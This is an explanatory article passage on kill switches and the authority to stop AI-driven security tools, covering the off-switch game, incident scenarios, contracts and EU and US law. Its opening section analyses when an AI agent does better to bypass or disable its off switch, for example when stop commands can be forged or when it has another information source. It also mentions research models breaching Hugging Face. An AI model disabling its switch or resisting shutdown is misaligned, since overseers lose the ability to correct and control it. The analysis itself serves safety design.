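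The last column of the table assumes a perfect judge and an intruder who sometimes forges a stop command, regardless of the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a signal to lightning striking the machine, since it carries no information about whether the action was good. If the chance of a forged stop is *f*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *f*) in the first example, which is still better than acting. At 99% confidence, a 2% chance of forgery makes bypassing the switch the better choice. Authenticating stop commands therefore preserves the machine's reason to obey, as well as keeping intruders out.

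An intruder might instead forge permission. If that happens with probability *g*, deferring in the first example is worth 6 − 8*g*, because a forged permission is worth the same to the person as acting blindly, −2. Deferring is still better than switching off while *g* is below 75%, but 40% of forgeries let a harmful action through.

Later analyses reach similar conclusions with different models. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the machine cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

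A very unsure machine asks about everything and achieves little, so designers can't simply make a machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this problem gets worse as the machine has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their machine can learn what is good only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

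The game does not describe most security tools. A firewall makes no decision about keeping its off switch, and even an agent built on a language model has no written table of values for engineers to inspect. The game is most useful for showing which conditions make obedience worthwhile, and engineers can change some of those conditions from outside the agent. If bypassing the switch also cuts off the model, as OpenAI intends with Control Room, acting without permission is worth 0 instead of 9.7. At 99% confidence, the machine would then do better to defer unless the person erred more than about 98% of the time. This works only while the agent cannot use another model.

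## Who has the authority to stop a tool

A working kill switch doesn't help if the person on shift isn't allowed to use it. The *ability* to stop a tool is technical and comes from a login, a password or access to the power supply. The *right* to stop it comes from a job description, a contract or a manager's order. A person with a *duty* to stop it would be at fault for leaving it running.

The authority, the ability and the duty to stop a tool often belong to different people. A night analyst may see a "pause" button in the console but have instructions to phone a manager before using it. The chief executive has the authority to order almost any stop but probably can't carry one out. Sometimes nobody has a duty to stop a faulty tool, while the payment card standard obliges online merchants to keep a security tool running. The tool can then do harm for hours even though everybody has followed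 the rules.

### Four companies at 03:00

Suppose a furniture retailer protects its systems with an AI agent made by a software vendor. An outside security provider operates the agent, which runs on a third firm's cloud servers. At 03:00 the agent mistakes a stock update for ransomware and begins isolating the retailer's order servers. The table shows one plausible arrangement, though real contracts vary.

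| Company | What it can stop | What it may stop | Who is awake | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The agent, through the console | Anything, if the security manager agrees | A warehouse supervisor without a console login | £20,000 an hour in sales |
| Security provider | The agent's work for this retailer | Single isolations, but not the agent itself | An analyst who watches 30 customers | Perhaps the contract |
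| Vendor | A rule or model version, for all customers | Whatever its terms of service allow | Support staff, with engineers on call | Some reputation, and compensation up to a cap |
| Cloud firm | The servers that run the agent | Servers that break its terms of use | Operators who don't know what the agent does | Almost nothing |

The provider's analyst is the only person who is awake, understands the problem and can pause the agent, but needs the retailer's permission to do so. At 03:10 the analyst notices the isolations and reconnects a server, but the agent isolates it again. The retailer's security manager answers the phone at 04:05 and agrees to a pause, and the servers are back by 04:15. The outage costs £25,000. If the analyst had been allowed to pause the agent without asking, the servers could have been back by 03:20, saving the retailer about £18,000.

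The vendor and the cloud firm are poor substitutes for the manager. If the vendor withdrew the rule for everyone, it might expose another customer that really was under attack. The cloud firm could shut down the agent's servers, but existing isolations would remain.

Most of the loss also falls on the retailer, which has the fewest staff working at night. Suppose the contract caps the vendor's liability at the yearly fee of £60,000. An eight-hour outage would cost £160,000, so the retailer would bear at least £100,000 even if the vendor were entirely at fault. The vendor therefore has less reason than the retailer to pay for an overnight support desk that can stop the agent for a single customer.

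### Why people may leave a faulty tool running

A person who switches off protection shortly before a breach is easy to blame, because the log records who gave the instruction and when. The harm from leaving a faulty tool on is spread among customers who can't place an order and employees who lose an hour's work, few of whom will know that someone could have stopped the tool.

The online shop with the faulty firewall shows how this could distort a decision. Leaving the firewall on for two hours cost the shop £40,000, while stopping it cost £20,000, including the risk of a breach. But suppose a breach during the stop would cost the manager their job, a loss they value at £200,000. If the chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000 each hour, stopping the firewall for two hours has an expected personal cost of £400. Leaving it on might carry a 5% chance of a reprimand that the manager would pay £2,000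 to avoid, an expected cost of £100. The manager is therefore better off leaving the firewall on, even though this costs the shop an extra £20,000.

An outside provider may have even more reason to wait before stopping a tool. Its customer bears the lost sales, while a breach during a pause could end the provider's contract and scare off other customers.

This is mostly argument, because direct evidence from security incidents is scarce. The US Navy captain who spoke of "erring on the side of caution" in 2003 was explaining why a patch was tested for a month before it was installed. Fear of blame may have contributed to the delay, but so may a reasonable fear that the patch would break something. Technical reviews rarely help, because they can explain a faulty file without mentioning who hesitated. Critics of CrowdStrike's analysis complained that it left out organisational causes of this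 kind.

Some customers gave up their firewall within hours during the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, which suggests that the incentive to wait before switching off a tool does not always prevail. Whole websites were down that day, so the harm was obvious and managers would have faced blame for doing nothing. The incentive to wait is probably strongest when a tool does moderate harm that few people notice, such as turning away one customer in fifty. Researchers could test this by comparing how long organisations leave faulty rules in place when the harm is visible and when it is not.

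### Deciding before the emergency

The simplest remedy is to name one owner for each tool, with the authority to stop it, and deputies who can do so when the owner is away. If a sole owner answers the phone on 80% of nights, nobody with authority can be reached on the other 20%. With two equally reliable deputies, the chance that nobody answers falls to 0.8% if their absences are independent. They may not be, because a company party or a failed phone network could make all three unreachable at once.

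Written stop criteria can let the analyst act without phoning the owner first. The shop's criteria might read: "If completed orders fall by 30% for ten minutes while the firewall's blocks rise, the analyst on duty switches the firewall to alert-only mode for up to two hours, then phones the owner." This rule both allows and requires the analyst to act, and it limits what the analyst can change and for how long. It relies on the shop's order records as well as the firewall's own figures.

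An intruder who learned the criteria for stopping the tool could try to meet them, for example by flooding the shop with traffic until orders fell. This risk is a good reason to keep the criteria secret and to authorise a narrow, temporary stop. Having no criteria would not remove the risk, because an analyst without them can also mistake a flood for a faulty firewall.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its research systems goes further by making a pause the default unless staff establish that the alert is false. The person on duty can no longer play it safe by doing nothing, and anyone who pauses a healthy job has followed instructions. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the human decision. The company also says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face.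 If so, staff would have had plenty of time to decide what to do, provided someone had been assigned that decision.

Pausing by default suits research, where a mistaken stop mainly delays the work. Stopping a security tool by mistake can let attackers in, so the default should be the narrowest stop that prevents the harm. The furniture retailer could let the analyst temporarily stop the agent from isolating order servers while the agent continues to protect everything else.

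Staff are more likely to believe they can use their authority to stop a tool if they are protected from blame. Suppose the online shop promises that nobody will lose their job over a stop that met the criteria. A breach would then bring the manager only an unpleasant inquiry, which they would pay £20,000 to avoid. The manager's expected personal cost of stopping the tool falls from £400 to £40, below the £100 cost of waiting. The promise should not cover somebody who disables a tool because it slows down their computer. The shop should also review decisions to leave a faulty tool on, or staff will learn that they are questioned only when they stop one.

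Authority also has to appear in the contracts, because an analyst at another company can't rely on the retailer's internal policy. The retailer could ask for these terms:

- **Pausing**: the security provider's analyst may pause the agent for up to two hours without asking, and the provider is not liable for a breach if the pause met the written criteria.
- **Updates**: the retailer may delay an update or try it on a few machines first, as CrowdStrike now allows, and the vendor states how quickly it will withdraw a faulty one.
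- **Contact**: an engineer who can stop the agent answers the phone within 15 minutes at any hour.
- **Exit**: the vendor hands over removal passwords and a usable copy of the retailer's rules, and states what installed agents do when the subscription ends.

The exit term matters because an agent might keep enforcing its last policy after the retailer loses its login to the console. All of these terms cost money, and a small company may be unable to negotiate them with a large vendor. It could still ask the vendor about them before buying, and run a drill at night to check the answers.

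### Nadella's emergency brake

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that someone with authority should always be able to pause an AI model or shut it down in the middle of a task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) explains his reasoning. Engineers can trace traditional software's behaviour to specific code, but companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Yet they give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

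Nadella therefore wants companies to treat an advanced model as an insider risk, like a capable employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. A company would limit the model's access, log its actions and keep the controls outside the model. In his view, whoever supplies a model should not also have authority over what it does. The company remains responsible, whatever assurances the provider gives.

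In the 03:00 example, this would give the retailer the right to stop the agent, regardless of who supplies the model. But the right is useful at that hour only if an authorised person is awake, so the retailer would have to extend it to the provider's analyst. Stopping the agent mid-task can also leave work that somebody has to finish by hand. For example, the agent may have isolated an infected laptop but not yet disabled the intruder's account.

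Another of Nadella's principles is that no important outcome should depend on a single model alone. If the retailer had a second model or a set of fixed rules ready, it could stop the first model without losing all its protection.

Microsoft's own automatic attack disruption only partly fits these principles, because customers cannot switch off the whole feature themselves. Nadella was writing about AI models, but his reasoning also applies to any simpler software that attack disruption may use, because a wrongly disabled account does the same harm whichever kind of program disabled it.

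### The law in December 2026

Several laws and proposals deal with stopping AI systems or postponing software updates, but most security tools fall outside their main requirements.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach security tools? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but these rules apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, rule on automatic updates | Law, but this rule applies only from 11 December 2027 | Home products, yes; business products, probably not |
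| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Yes, if they use AI and the organisation adopts it |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 | Only through the AI models they use |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the ability, the right and the duty to stop a system, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

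The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Lost sales alone would not trigger this duty.

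A "safe state" is easier to define for a machine tool than for a firewall, because the firewall's provider would have to decide for each use whether it should fail open or fail closed.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If a type and model of system is already on the market by the relevant date, its provider can generally keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Some high-risk systems may therefore lack a compliant stop button for years afterwards.

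Most security tools will probably not count as high-risk. The Act's recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the safety components of critical infrastructure but excludes those "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI system that watches a power grid's communication networks for attacks is not high-risk, but one that runs cameras or radar to protect the grid's physical perimeter is.

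The network monitor in that example only alerts staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An AI agent that can isolate a control computer is harder to classify. The recital appears to exclude it too, if cybersecurity is its only purpose. But the Act's definition of a safety component, as amended in July 2026, includes a component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property, and wrongly isolating a control computer could do that. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not override its articles, so the provider of such an agent should not assume the agent is exempt.

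The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take the same position as the recital, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Commission describes its examples as incomplete and open to change, so they don't settle the case of an agent that acts.

A security tool could also count as high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require an outside conformity assessment. An endpoint agent on office laptops would normally meet neither condition. A tool that a company also uses to evaluate its employees' behaviour might come under the Act's separate category for employment.

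#### Automatic updates and the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for digital products, including security software, and applies in full from 11 December 2027. According to Prighter's *Annex I*, products must, where applicable, install security updates automatically by default and give users an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone updates.

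This opt-out sounds like the control that hospitals and airlines lacked in July 2024, but this law may not give it to them. Prighter's *Recital 56* explains that the requirements on automatic updates do not apply to products intended for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. Vendors therefore do not have to make updates automatic for these customers. But the exemption also removes the requirement to offer an opt-out, so a hospital that buys a product with automatic updates will probably need a contract that lets it delay them.

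Even a home user's opt-out may not cover every update. The requirement applies to security updates that address vulnerabilities in the product. CrowdStrike's faulty file described new attack behaviour and did not fix a flaw in the agent, so a similar file might fall outside the requirement.

Other parts of the European Union's Act are more useful to business customers. Manufacturers can depart from the essential security requirements only if the product is tailor-made and the business customer explicitly agrees. A vendor of a standard product therefore can't use its contract to remove any opt-out that the law requires.

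Manufacturers must also offer a contact point that does not rely entirely on automated tools. An email address is enough, so this doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer at night. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to tell users about any severe security incident and any steps users can take in response. The Act's example of such an incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. It is less clear whether a manufacturer's own faulty update would count.

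#### NIST's guidance and the US bill

The first version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations have a way to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't match its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. This applies to AI security tools as much as to any other AI. The retailer in the 03:00 example had neglected to assign that responsibility. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides who holds the authority.

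The US AI Kill Switch Act would impose binding requirements on AI developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

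Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The higher penalty for defiance makes sense if orders come only when harm is under way, but a developer that never built the capability might be unable to obey an order.

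The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Few security vendors would meet the bill's revenue and computing thresholds, so it would not require most security tools to have an off switch. It could still stop those tools if the government ordered a developer to shut down a model they relied on. Every security agent using that model would lose it at once, including agents that were working well. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity.

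This can happen without the bill. Lieu's office notes that the Department of Commerce had already used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. So in the 03:00 example, the government and the model's developer can also stop the agent, and neither needs the retailer's consent. The retailer can't prevent such an order, but it can ask the vendor which model the agent uses and what would replace that model if it were suddenly shut down.
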